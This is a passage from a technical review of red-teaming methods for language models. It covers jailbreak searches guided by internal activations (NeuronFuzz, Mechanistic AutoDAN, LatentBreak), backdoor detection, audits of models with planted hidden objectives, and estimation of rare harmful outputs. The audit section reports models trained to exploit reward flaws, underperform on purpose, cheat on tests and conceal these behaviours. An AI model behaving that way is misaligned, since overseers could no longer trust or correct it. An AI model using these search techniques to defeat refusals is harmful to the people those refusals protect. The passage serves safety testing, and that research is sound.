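During fuzzing, NeuronFuzz picks a template and computes the gradient of S with respect to each of its tokens. A small language model trained to fill in blanks then proposes replacements for the tokens with the largest gradients. The harmful request stays unchanged. Each new version needs only a prefill pass, and versions with lower alarm scores receive higher rewards and more mutations. The target model generates a response only at the end, when NeuronFuzz checks whether the final prompt works.

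To test whether the score tracks success, Xu and colleagues put 4,000 harmful requests into 20 templates not used in training. Across five models, average scores ranged from 0.49 to 0.63 for successful prompts and from 0.91 to 0.97 for failed ones. For three of the models, they also sorted the prompts by score into ten groups. The rank correlations between the groups' scores and success rates were between −0.93 and −0.98, where −1 would mean that the success rate rose with every step down in score.

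These correlations are for groups of prompts, whose success is much easier to predict than that of a single prompt. If success rose steadily from 10% in the highest-scoring group to 30% in the lowest, the correlation would be −1, yet 70% of the prompts in the lowest-scoring group would still fail. Xu and colleagues also used this correlation to choose their type of classifier. The other four types they tried on the same neurons had average correlations between −0.58 and −0.89. The prompts used 20 different templates, so part of the correlation may come from telling strong templates from weak ones, whereas the fuzzer has to rank close variants of one template.

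The other two models produced too few successes for this analysis. Of the 4,000 prompts, 1.2% succeeded on Gemma-4-E4B and 0.35% (14 prompts) on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. Pass-or-fail feedback is weakest on these two models, so a fuzzer needs the score most there, but they also provide the least evidence that the score ranks prompts well.

### Discovery rates, responses and time

Xu and colleagues then ran a separate search for each of 100 harmful requests. They compared NeuronFuzz with four other methods, among them LLM-Fuzzer, a pass-or-fail fuzzer by the developers of GPTFUZZER. The table gives the discovery rate, the share of requests for which a search found a working prompt:

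| Model | Untouched templates | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | LLM-Fuzzer | NeuronFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 36% | 97% | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25% | 91% | 86% | 81% | 97% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1-14B | 18% | 19% | 47% | 94% | 93% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 4% | 28% | 21% | 37% | 49% | 76% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0% | 0% | 19% | 43% | 48% | 96% |

On the first three models, at least one ordinary method came within six points of NeuronFuzz. NeuronFuzz had large leads on the other two, which rarely fail.

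The costs per successful request, with the range over the models, were:

| Method | Responses generated | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 1 | 587–634 |
| AutoDAN | 15–54 | 470–725 |
| PAIR | 16–22 | 43–59 |
| LLM-Fuzzer | 180–304 | 98–134 |
| NeuronFuzz | 1 | 51–73 |

NeuronFuzz needs only one response by design, but PAIR was still faster on three of the five models, even though it generated at least 16 responses per success. However, these times exclude failed searches, and PAIR failed on 57% of requests to GPT-OSS-20B. Building NeuronFuzz's alarm score took another 18.5 minutes per model on average.

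Success rates like these are comparable only within one study. Xu and colleagues measured 91% for GCG and 81% for PAIR, while *Activation-Guided Local Editing for Jailbreaking Attacks* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports 16.5% and 18% on the same Llama model. The two teams used different requests and judges, and Wang and colleagues counted only responses with the highest possible harm rating. In their own method, a language model disguises the request, and activations are then used to choose small word edits. This method succeeded on 68.5% to 89% of requests across six models, compared with 53% to 77% for AutoDAN, but the comparison does not separate the effects of the disguise and the edits.

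Prompts that NeuronFuzz found on one model often worked on others. Xu and colleagues optimised templates on Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B together, then applied them unchanged to other models. The best template succeeded on an average of 69.6% of requests across eight other models that the researchers ran themselves or had not optimised against. Across six models available through an interface, it averaged 44.1%, ranging from 17% on Grok-4.5 to 85% on Gemini-2.5-Pro. Requests without a template succeeded at most 8% of the time. The templates began as handwritten jailbreaks, so some of the transfer may come from the original text. Testing the original templates on the same models would show how much.

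Adding source models did not always help. When the researchers added Gemma-3-4B to the original pair, the success rate on one Qwen model fell from 68% to 29%, despite a longer search. They observed that the gradients from the three models pointed in less consistent directions.

### Taking NeuronFuzz apart

NeuronFuzz combines a choice of neurons, a continuous score and a gradient that picks which words to change. Xu and colleagues replaced these parts one at a time:

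| Model | Version | Discovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Full method | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Neurons chosen by a simpler statistic | 82% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No shared templates in the training pairs | 74% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Random neurons | 16% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Full method | 99% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Alarm score, random word positions | 21% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Pass-or-fail feedback, random word positions | 4% |

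Random neurons gave a lower result (16%) than untouched templates (25%). Unguided but harmless mutations should have given a figure close to 25%, so minimising a meaningless score apparently damaged templates that already worked. The gap from 16% to 100% therefore overstates what the right neurons add to an ordinary template.

LLM-Fuzzer also uses pass-or-fail feedback, but it reached 48% on the same model and from the same starting templates, compared with 4% for the weakened NeuronFuzz. LLM-Fuzzer has a large language model expand, shorten, combine or rephrase whole templates, while the weakened NeuronFuzz could only swap a few words. LLM-Fuzzer also ran for five times as many rounds. Pass-or-fail feedback works badly with small word swaps, but the choice of mutator may matter as much as the feedback.

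With the same mutator, the continuous score raised discovery from 4% to 21%, and using the gradient to choose the positions raised it to 99%. Most of the gain therefore came from the gradient, which makes NeuronFuzz partly a gradient search, like those that target a refusal direction. Random word swaps guided only by the alarm score found fewer than half as many jailbreaks as LLM-Fuzzer. Nobody has reported the natural next experiment, which is to run LLM-Fuzzer's mutator with the alarm score instead of the judge's verdict.

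### Mechanistic AutoDAN and the reversed probe

A genetic search offers a cleaner view of feedback, because it chooses its mutations without gradients. AutoDAN starts from a handwritten jailbreak, creates a population of variants with synonyms and reordered sentences, and breeds the next generation from the highest-scoring ones. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Safety Risks of Large Language Models through Concept Activation Vector*, replaced its score with one from a probe. For an added text S, their search minimises

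P(e_S) · ‖e_S − e‖

where e and e_S are the last-layer activations without and with the added text, and P is the probe's estimate that the model regards the input as malicious. The second factor discourages large changes that could garble the response. Taken literally, the product is smallest when the added text changes nothing, because the distance is then zero, so the method relies on starting from text that already has a strong effect.

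In Mechanistic AutoDAN, Collu and colleagues moved the probe to an earlier layer. Scoring a candidate then requires only part of a forward pass. In each iteration, the best few candidates still go through the whole model, and a judge reads the responses. On Qwen-3.6-27B, which has 64 layers, the results for 100 requests were:

| Source of the score | Probe accuracy | Success | Search time per iteration | Whole attack |
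|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative opening (AutoDAN) | none | 89% | 17.4 s | 868 s |
| Linear probe, layer 1 | 88.2% | 32% | 1.5 s | 1,176 s |
| Linear probe, layer 10 | 96.7% | 82% | 4.8 s | 754 s |
| Small network, layer 10 | 98.3% | 79% | 4.3 s | 770 s |
| Small network, layer 29 | 99.5% | 82% | 7.1 s | 837 s |
| Linear probe, layer 32 | 99.5% | 73% | 8.2 s | 1,000 s |

Collu and colleagues summarise their results as a 60% to 72% cut in search time for the layer-10 probes. Based on the figures here, the cut is about 72% to 75% for those probes and 53% to 60% for the two deeper ones. The success rate fell from 89% to between 73% and 82%. With 100 requests, chance could explain a drop of seven points, but probably not one of 16.

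The whole attack became only slightly faster, or in some cases slower. Dividing its duration by the average number of iterations gives about 44 seconds per iteration for AutoDAN and 32 for the linear probe at layer 10. In both cases, about 27 of those seconds were spent outside the search, mostly on generating and judging full responses, which the probe does not speed up. The probe-guided searches also needed more iterations, averaging 23 to 29 from layer 10 onwards, compared with 20 for AutoDAN. Attack times varied so much between requests that Collu and colleagues do not consider the differences in total time statistically significant.

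Prompts from the layer-10 searches transferred better than AutoDAN's. Those found on the 27B model with the linear probe succeeded on 74% of requests to Llama-3.2-3B and 50% of requests to Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B, while AutoDAN's succeeded on 66% and 27%.

On those two smaller models, the probes seemed to do as well as AutoDAN at about half the search time. Reversing the probe's score revealed why. As with the first-layer probe on the Llama model, the direction hardly mattered for the deeper probes or on the Qwen model, where success changed by at most seven points:

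| Model and probe | Normal direction | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, linear, layer 10 | 96% | 96% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, linear, layer 14 | 92% | 99% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B, linear, layer 17 | 87% | 89% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B, small network, layer 17 | 82% | 89% |

The starting template alone succeeded on 34% of requests to the Llama model and 4% to the Qwen model, so the search clearly helped. It succeeded by producing many variants and testing some of them on the full model. If each tested variant has a 10% chance of working, 30 independent tests find at least one success 96% of the time, regardless of how the search ranks them. NeuronFuzz generates only one response per search, so it can't make up for a bad score by testing more variants. This may be why random neurons hurt its performance so much.

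The control shows only that these searches did not need the probes' scores; the probes may still measure refusal. Collu and colleagues did not run the control on the 27B model. On that model, the starting template never worked and success depended heavily on the probe's layer, which suggests that the score did guide the search. A random score would be a better baseline there than a reversed one, because a search that selects for refusal could do worse than an unguided search, and beating it would then exaggerate the probe's value.

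### Replacing words in the request

NeuronFuzz and Mechanistic AutoDAN change the text around a request. Mura, Piras and colleagues (2025), in *LatentBreak*, change the request itself. A language model proposes substitutes for each word, and the search accepts one if it brings the prompt's activation closer to the average activation μ of harmless prompts:

d = ‖z(p′) − μ‖

Here z(p′) is the activation of the edited prompt at a chosen layer. A second check, also by a language model, rejects edits that change the request's intent. After each pass over the words, the target model answers the edited prompt and a judge evaluates the response.

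LatentBreak succeeded on 6% to 87% of 159 requests, depending on which of 13 models it attacked. On models that were easy to attack, other attacks often did better. On three models specially trained to resist attacks, LatentBreak succeeded on 22%, 24% and 6% of requests, while the best of four other white-box attacks reached 9%, 2% and 0%. Its prompts were only slightly longer than the originals.

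LatentBreak's prompts pass some filters for improbable text, as Mura and colleagues emphasise, but not others. A filter that scores each prompt by its least probable stretch of ten tokens stopped few of them, though it stopped every AutoDAN prompt. When the filter averaged over the whole prompt instead, LatentBreak's success rate on Gemma-7B fell from 60% to zero, while all of AutoDAN's successful prompts got through.

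Their most useful experiment kept the search and the mutator fixed and changed only the feedback. One version accepted substitutions that moved the activation towards μ, and the other accepted those that made an affirmative opening more likely. On 50 requests per model, the results were:

| Model | No edits | Feedback from the opening | Feedback from activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 6% | 8% | 54% |
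| Qwen-7B | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| Phi-3-mini | 0% | 10% | 54% |
| Vicuna-13B | 24% | 30% | 72% |
| Mistral-7B | 14% | 24% | 58% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0% | 0% | 6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0% | 0% | 16% |

This is stronger evidence for internal feedback than a comparison between whole attacks, because both versions could change prompts in the same ways. However, the choice of layer may have favoured the internal version. Mura and colleagues chose the layer for each model partly by trying every layer on 50 requests from the same collection and keeping the one with the highest success rate. If the comparison used those same 50 requests, this choice may have fitted the internal score to them, with no equivalent tuning of the output score. Testing a version that accepted random substitutions would also show how much either kind of feedback adds.

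The choice of mutator mattered here too. Replacing GPT-4o-mini with a smaller fill-in-the-blank model lowered the success rate on six of the seven models, for example from 72% to 48% on Vicuna-13B and from 16% to 4% on Llama-3-8B, and raised it slightly on Gemma-7B.

Unlike the other two methods, editing the request risks making it milder, and the model may then comply with the milder version. In one example that Mura and colleagues present as a success, a request about forging a prescription became one about composing a prescription, and the model replied with an ordinary outline of what a prescription contains.

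### Why an accurate probe can be a poor guide

On the 27B model, the linear probe at layer 32 was more accurate than the one at layer 10 but led to fewer jailbreaks. Accuracy measures how well a probe separates harmful requests from harmless ones, but every candidate in a search contains a harmful request, so the probe has to rank prompts within the harmful class. A probe that scores every harmful prompt above 0.9 and every harmless one below 0.1 has perfect accuracy, even if it gives the highest scores to the jailbreaks that work.

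NeuronFuzz's ablations show the same gap. Choosing neurons by the simpler statistic barely reduced how well the score separated harmful from harmless requests (from 0.989 to 0.974, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). But the score's rank correlation with jailbreak success weakened from −0.96 to −0.74, and discovery fell from 100% to 82%.

The label can also describe the wrong property. A tester wants to know whether the model will refuse, which is not the same as whether the request is harmful. Wang and colleagues trained separate classifiers for the two properties and reached about 90% accuracy for refusal and 99% for harmfulness, so the classifier for refusal, the behaviour the search is trying to change, was the less accurate one.

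Even a score that ranks ordinary candidates well can lose its meaning under optimisation. Suppose the score's apparent improvement s is the sum of a real weakening of refusal t and an unrelated error e, both normally distributed with mean zero. If their standard deviations are σₜ and σₑ, the expected real effect at a given score is

E[t | s] = s · σₜ² / (σₜ² + σₑ²)

With σₜ = 1 and σₑ = 3, the highest-scoring of 1,000 random candidates appears to improve by about 10 units, but only about 1 unit is real. Choosing the highest-scoring candidate mostly selects for errors that raise the score. Using a gradient can make this worse, because it finds the words that most affect the score, whether or not they also affect refusal. For example, Winninger and colleagues' searches satisfied their probes but produced cake recipes.

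In NeuronFuzz, the alarm score tracked refusal more closely. When Xu and colleagues optimised one template for many requests at once, success rose as the alarm score fell, and both levelled off before the search ended. In the earlier test with handwritten templates, harmless requests scored close to 0 and direct harmful ones close to 1, while successful jailbreaks averaged about 0.5 to 0.6. The researchers built a jailbreak detector that flags scores in the middle, and it caught 88% of successful jailbreaks while flagging 5% of other prompts. These results are a reason for caution about pushing the score ever lower, because the handwritten jailbreaks provided little evidence about what the score means when a search drives it towards 0.

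LatentBreak's results suggest that a prompt can succeed without reaching the harmless region. Mura and colleagues plotted activations from two models in two dimensions and found that LatentBreak's successful prompts had barely moved from the original harmful ones, while prompts from other attacks formed compact clusters nearer the harmless prompts. The plots are only a qualitative check, but they suggest that distance to the harmless average can usefully guide a search even if it doesn't measure how close the model is to complying.

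A tester can check for this separation by generating responses to a sample of prompts from late in the search and remeasuring the correlation with success. Mechanistic AutoDAN similarly runs its best candidates through the full model in every iteration, and generating those full responses takes most of its running time.

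## Finding hidden behaviours and very rare outputs

A tester trying to break a model's refusals knows what failure looks like and can measure whether a prompt brings the model closer to it. The tester has less information when someone has planted a behaviour in the model without revealing what it is, or when a known failure is so rare that thousands of tests never produce it.

### Adding noise to activations

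A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. To plant one, an attacker might add a small patch to a few training images and give them all the same label. The trained classifier then works normally on ordinary images but assigns this label, the target class, to any image with the patch. A tester who has never seen the patch is unlikely to find it by chance.

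Ren, Luo and Li (2026), in *APEX*, look for signs of the backdoor without the trigger. They run the classifier on an ordinary image and add random noise after every activation function:

ã = φ(z) + σξ

Here φ(z) is the layer's normal output, ξ is fresh random noise and σ sets the noise's strength. The run is typically repeated 1,000 times to count how often the network predicts each class. The counts depend on the image at low noise but almost entirely on the network's weights at high noise.

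In the two-neuron network, the input has little effect on the failure rate when the added noise is large. The neurons add up to 0.6 for the input (0.8, 0.6) and to 0 for (0.2, 0.4), and the network fails when this sum exceeds 0.99. Adding noise with σ = 1 to both neurons makes the network fail in 39% of runs for the first input and 24% for the second. With σ = 10, the failure rates are 49% and 47%.

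With strong noise added to their activations, clean classifiers spread their predictions over many classes, while backdoored ones predicted the target class almost every time. This held for five backdoor attacks on three combinations of architecture and dataset. Strong noise on the input image also made predictions independent of the image but did not concentrate them on the target class, so access to activations helped here.

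The method identifies the target class but not the trigger. It also worked less well on a vision transformer, whose predictions concentrated on the target class and then partly spread out again as the noise increased. All the experiments used image classifiers. A backdoored language model is harder to examine this way, because its planted behaviour may be a style of answer or a flaw in the code it writes, and no single output label represents either.

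### Steering vectors without a target behaviour

Random noise moves activations in every direction at once. Mack and Turner (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, instead search for individual directions that have a large effect. They add a vector v to the output of an early feed-forward block and train it to change the activations in a later layer as much as possible. In simplified form, the search maximises

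‖a(x; v) − a(x; 0)‖, with ‖v‖ = R

where a(x; v) is the later activation on prompt x and R fixes the vector's length. The objective doesn't mention any behaviour. The tester generates text with each vector and reads it to find out what the vector does. From a single prompt, the method found vectors that overrode safety training, triggered backdoors and revealed hidden capabilities.

The choice of R affects what the search can find. Suppose moving along one direction changes the later activation by 3 per unit of length. Moving along another changes it by only 0.5 per unit, but beyond length 3 it also triggers a planted behaviour, which adds 20 to the change. With R = 2, the search picks the first direction, because it produces a change of 6 and the second produces a change of 1. With R = 4, the changes are 12 and 22, so the search picks the second direction and finds the planted behaviour.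 A much larger R could make the model produce gibberish.

Mack later reported a faster algorithm and tested it on a password-locked model, one trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. One vector it found raised the model's score on a set of mathematics problems from 3% to 23%. A single vector can hold little mathematical skill, so the model probably had the ability already. Given ten or more prompts, the algorithm tends to find vectors for the most prominent concept in them, such as jailbreak vectors from harmful requests. Choosing the prompts can therefore partly target the search, even though the objective does not. A follow-up, *Deep Causal Transcoding*, trains a small network to imitate how changes to the residual stream propagate through ten or more layers, then uses that network's weights as steering vectors.

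Such a vector does not show that a prompt can trigger the behaviour, but it tells the tester what to look for.

### Auditing models with planted behaviours

Researchers can test these tools by planting a behaviour and checking whether investigators find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes two such studies from 2025. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, three of four human teams discovered a model's hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in its reward. In the other study, black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed. But human teams are scarce and can't repeat the exercise once they know the answer.

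Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, as the investigator. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. Half the versions learned the behaviour from sample conversations and half from fictional documents describing it. The researchers then trained every version not to admit to its behaviour. The agent investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools, and an investigation counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

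| Tools available to the agent | Access to internals | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | No | 35.5% |
| Chat and continuations of raw text, with varied prompts | No | 58.0% |
| Chat and text the model writes in the user's role, with varied prompts | No | 53.2% |
| Chat and forced openings to responses, with varied prompts | No | 51.6% |
| Chat and steering towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

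A second language model wrote the varied prompts. Without these prompts, the same three black-box techniques reached 34.5% to 35.0%, no better than ordinary chat, so most of the improvement came from the prompts.

The five white-box tools were two kinds of steering, sparse autoencoders, a method that reads the model's provisional output at a middle layer, and "activation oracles", which are language models trained to describe activations in words. On models trained on documents and given the weaker protection against confessing, these tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. Raw-text continuation with varied prompts reached 86.6% on the same models, probably because it resembled their training documents. With the stronger protection, the white-box tools lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on average.

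Internal tools helped with some behaviours. On one model version that was selectively sceptical of AI regulation, the agent succeeded in one of 16 runs with chat alone, eight with sparse autoencoder features and 14 with an activation oracle. But two black-box tools reached 15. In another case, the autoencoder showed features for competitive programming problems in a model that cheated on programming tests, but the agent asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating. Honesty steering made models claim faults they did not have, which sent the agent after false leads.

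This is good evidence that black-box tools worked better for this agent, but weaker evidence about the value of internal access. The three tools that read activations used a fixed set of 50 general prompts, whereas the best black-box tools wrote prompts to suit the investigation. A behaviour that appears only in particular contexts may be hard to detect in activations on general prompts. The study did not combine tailored prompts with activation readings. The agent also ran on a small 2025 model, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable agents to make better use of raw tools.

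### How Anthropic uses internal tools

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) have since developed a tool whose output is easier for an investigator to use, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They train two language models together. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description. The training rewards accurate reconstruction, which does not guarantee that a description is true, so the researchers checked their findings with independent methods. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, researchers used the tool to find cases where the model internally represented the situation as a test but its output did not mention this. Agents with the tool also did better than baselines at investigating a deliberately misaligned model.

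*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains why Anthropic's interpretability team now concentrates on uses like these, after years of trying to explain neural networks completely. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output reveals less. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. The team also investigates why models misbehaved in real incidents, including cyberattacks on real systems.

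Both uses help to recognise or explain something the model has already done, not to search for inputs that make it fail.

### Estimating the chance of an output too rare to sample

A tester may know which output to worry about and still never observe it. Suppose a model produces that output only when two internal quantities, a and b, are both high. Each is high on one prompt in 1,000, and they are independent, so the output appears on one prompt in a million. A tester who tries 10,000 random prompts has a 99% chance of never seeing the output, and would then estimate its probability as zero.

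Importance sampling draws prompts from a different distribution, in which the output is more common, and corrects for the change. If p(x) is the normal probability of prompt x and q(x) its probability under the new distribution, the estimate from n draws is

(1/n) · Σ f(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

where f(x) is 1 if the model produces the output and 0 otherwise. Suppose the new distribution makes each triggering prompt 100,000 times as likely. About 100 of 1,000 draws then produce the output, each counts for 1/100,000, and the estimate is one in a million. Random sampling would need about 111 million prompts for the same precision. But the tester has to know which prompts to favour, which is the same problem that red teaming faces.

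Extrapolation from activations avoids that search. Among the 10,000 random prompts, about ten have a high a and another ten have a high b. Combining every a with every b gives 100 million artificial pairs, and about 100 of them have both values high. The estimate is again one in a million, even though the tester has found no prompt that produces the output.

This estimate depends on a and b being independent. If they are never high together, the true probability is zero, but the estimate is still one in a million. If b is high on a tenth of the prompts where a is high, the true probability is one in 10,000, and the estimate is 100 times too low.

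*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared the two approaches on transformers with one, two and four layers. The outputs were single tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, which the researchers measured by running about 4.3 billion random inputs. Each method could make only 65,536 model calls. The importance samplers used gradients to favour tokens that made the output more likely, and one adapted GCG's token search. The main extrapolation method split each final activation into two uncorrelated parts and recombined them as in the example.

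Importance sampling was more accurate than the other approach, and both beat random sampling. But the scoring rule gave an infinite score to an estimate of zero, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates before scoring them, using a formula fitted to known probabilities that a tester in practice would not have.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) repeated the comparison without that adjustment. The importance samplers often returned zero for the rarest outputs, while extrapolation tended to overestimate. Their method, multilevel splitting, breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. It starts with many activations, keeps those closest to producing the output, makes varied copies of them and repeats. If a tenth survive each round, six rounds correspond to a probability of one in a million. The activations come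 from a fitted distribution, so errors in the fit affect the estimate, and some activations may be ones that no prompt produces.

Which method did best depended on the cost of each kind of error. For a true probability P and an estimate E, Wu and Hilton's scoring rule is

P/E − ln(P/E) − 1

The scoring rule penalises underestimates more than overestimates. An estimate ten times too low scores 6.7 and one ten times too high scores 1.4, with lower scores being better. Extrapolation beat splitting under this rule because it overestimated. When Parulekar and Liu penalised both errors about equally, splitting was better on two of the three models and about as good on the third. A tester worried about catastrophic failures might reasonably prefer the method that overestimates.

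Researchers can also estimate probabilities without running the model on any inputs. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) starts from a description of the input distribution and calculates how its averages, correlations and higher-order statistics change from layer to layer. The method's advantage over sampling grew as the event became rarer. So far it applies only to simple feedforward networks, mostly with random, untrained weights, so it is far from working on a language model.

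### Rare responses to a single prompt

The estimates so far concern rare prompts, but responses are partly random, so a model may occasionally give a harmful answer to a prompt it normally refuses. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests, without jailbreaks, to five models. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave one response to each, always choosing the most likely token. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled responses to each, 74.0% of the requests received at least one harmful answer. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1.0% to 27.1%.

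Errors by the judge could inflate these figures. If a judge wrongly flags one in 10,000 harmless responses on average, it has a 63% chance of flagging at least one in a set of 10,000 harmless responses.

Angell and colleagues combine importance sampling with steering to measure such small probabilities. They edit the model's activations to make it less likely to refuse, generate responses from the edited model, and weight each response by how likely the original model was to write it. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. They could estimate a probability of about one in 10,000 from 500 responses, whereas 500 responses from the original model would have a 5% chance of including a harmful one.

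The weighting also avoids the problem of unreachable steered states, because the original model can assign a probability to any text the steered model writes. A response that the original model would almost never give therefore adds almost nothing to the estimate. But the estimate applies only to the exact wording of the request, and even innocent rewording could change the probability by several orders of magnitude.

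### What remains when a search stops

A tester who stops a fuzzing campaign also has to estimate what it missed. If n independent random tests all pass, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, because a higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. After a million passing tests, the upper bound on the failure rate is about three in a million. Lowering it to one in a billion would take about three billion passing tests.

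When tests have found some faults, the Good–Turing estimate, a standard method from statistics, gives the chance that the next test will reveal a new one:

chance of a new fault ≈ f₁ / n

f₁ is the number of faults that exactly one test has found. If a million tests revealed 20 faults, four of them only once, the chance that the next test reveals a new fault is about four in a million. The campaign nearly missed the faults it found only once, so their number indicates how many similar faults it did miss.

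Both calculations assume that the tests are random draws from the inputs of interest. Guided fuzzing breaks this assumption by design, so NeuronFuzz's high discovery rates, for example, do not show how often ordinary users would produce a jailbreak. Wu and Hilton point out that any red-teaming method can become an importance sampler if the tester can calculate how likely each prompt was under both the search and normal use. Most guided searches do not record the probabilities this requires.

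*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) extends estimates from a small test to a large deployment. It measures the probability that each test query produces the unwanted behaviour under repeated sampling, then uses extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large values, to predict the highest probability among many more queries. Angell and colleagues used their own estimates, which need less compute, to make similar forecasts for queries they had not tested. These forecasts depend on future queries resembling the test queries, so they may not hold for users who deliberately search for jailbreaks.

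## What internal guidance costs and when it beats unguided search

A tester with a fixed budget can run many cheap tests, or fewer tests that each take longer because they involve analysing the model. Suppose an unguided test costs c₀ and finds a failure with probability p₀, while a guided test costs c₁ and finds one with probability p₁. If the tests are independent, a failure costs c₀/p₀ on average without guidance and c₁/p₁ with it. Guidance is therefore worthwhile only if

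p₁ / p₀ > c₁ / c₀

A method that triples the success rate but quadruples the compute per test uses more compute to find each failure. In the two-neuron network, random testing needs 199 tests on average and gradient search needs 1.33 starts, so gradient search uses less compute as long as one start takes less than about 149 times the compute of an ordinary test.

Many internal methods also require one-time setup work S, such as training a probe. If guidance lowers the average work needed to find a failure from a to b, the savings offset the setup after S / (a − b) failures. A tester who needs only one failure may never save enough to offset it.

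### What testing theory predicts

Böhme and Paul (2015), in *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing*, compared random testing with an idealised systematic method. They divide a program's inputs into k partitions, and within each partition either every input reveals the same error or none does. The systematic method never samples a partition twice, but each of its tests takes c times as long as a random one. Both methods aim to sample partitions that together contain a share x of all inputs. Random testing gets there first, on average, if c is above

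1 / (e · x · (1 − x))

where e is about 2.718. For x = 90% the limit is 4.1, so if a random test takes 10 milliseconds, a systematic test must take less than 41.

The limit comes from the inputs that random testing misses. After n random tests, a partition with a share p of the inputs is still unsampled with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the partition adds p(1 − p)ⁿ to the expected untested share. This contribution peaks at about 1/(e · n), when p is close to 1/n. With k partitions, the expected untested share is at most about k/(e · n), so random testing needs at most about k/(e · (1 − x)) tests to cover an expected share x of the inputs. The systematic method needs about x · k tests, and the limit is the random test count divided by this number.

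This calculation assumes the worst size for every partition at once, so the real break-even point is often lower. If all partitions are the same size, random testing needs k · ln(1/(1 − x)) tests, and a systematic test must take less than 26 milliseconds instead of 41. In Böhme and Paul's simulations, the systematic method also had to be significantly faster than their limit.

They also considered a tester with 1,000 partitions to search and only enough time for 500 random tests. If the only failing partition contains 1% of all inputs, random testing finds the failure 99% of the time. An equally fast systematic method samples half the partitions, so it finds the failure only 50% of the time. If the failing partition contains one input in 10,000, random testing finds the failure 4.9% of the time, and the systematic method does better even if its tests take ten times as long. Guidance is therefore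 most valuable for rare failures. This fits the results for NeuronFuzz, whose lead was largest on the two models that rarely failed.

Böhme and Paul propose starting with random tests and switching to systematic ones once those are expected to discover more per unit of time. In 24,000 simulations, this hybrid roughly matched or beat the better of the two methods. SAGE's developers gave similar advice from experience.

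The theory favors guided search because it assumes more uniform partitions than any known internal signal produces when dividing prompts. Even in the two-neuron network, passing and failing inputs share an activation pattern. The theory also assumes that the same input always gives the same result, which is not true of a language model that samples its responses.

### The rising cost of new failures

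In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) ran more than four CPU-years of fuzzing on almost 300 open-source programs to study how the computing needed grows as a campaign continues. Finding the same bugs twice as fast required twice as many machines, but each additional vulnerability took exponentially more time.

If a system has one failure that appears in 1 of 100 tests, another in 1 of 1,000, another in 1 of 10,000, and so on, each new failure takes about ten times as many tests to find as the last. Guidance that makes every test ten times as effective will then find only about one more failure in the same time. Guidance helps more if its advantage grows as failures become rarer, as it does with a constraint solver.

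Coverage feedback can slow the search for easy bugs but greatly speed up the search for hard ones. If feedback doubles the time each test takes, finding a bug that 1 in 100 random inputs triggers also takes twice as long. A hard bug might require four particular bytes, which the program checks one after another. Black-box fuzzing would need about 4.3 billion random inputs to find it, while a fuzzer that saves each partial match and changes one random byte at a time would need about 4,100.

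Feedback does not always slow testing down. *FuzzBox* (Cesarano and Natella, 2025) ran embedded software in an emulator to inject inputs and record coverage without rebuilding the software. Compared with black-box fuzzing, it ran twice as many tests in the same time, increased coverage by about 58% and found bugs faster. Some of this gain came from the higher speed, so the comparison does not isolate the value of feedback.

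### What an efficiency claim must count

Microsoft's *Equation of a Fuzzing Curve* divides the cost of fuzzing into a cost per iteration, a cost for handling each bug and a one-time setup cost. For language models, a fair comparison needs more detail:

| Cost | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Forward and backward passes | A backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as a forward pass |
| Generated tokens | Generating a token takes much longer than reading one during prefill |
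| Judge calls | Some methods need a verdict on hundreds of responses per success |
| Failed searches | Leaving them out favours methods that succeed only on easy requests |
| Setup | A probe trained on one model does not work on another |
| Human effort | Someone has to find the internal mechanism before a search can use it |

The comparison also depends on how compute is measured. *Claudini* (Panfilov, Romov and colleagues, 2026) gives competing attacks the same number of arithmetic operations. It estimates 2N operations per token for a forward pass and 4N for a backward pass, where N is the number of model parameters. By this measure, generating 200 tokens takes as much compute as reading 200, so counting operations understates the benefit of methods that stop after prefill.

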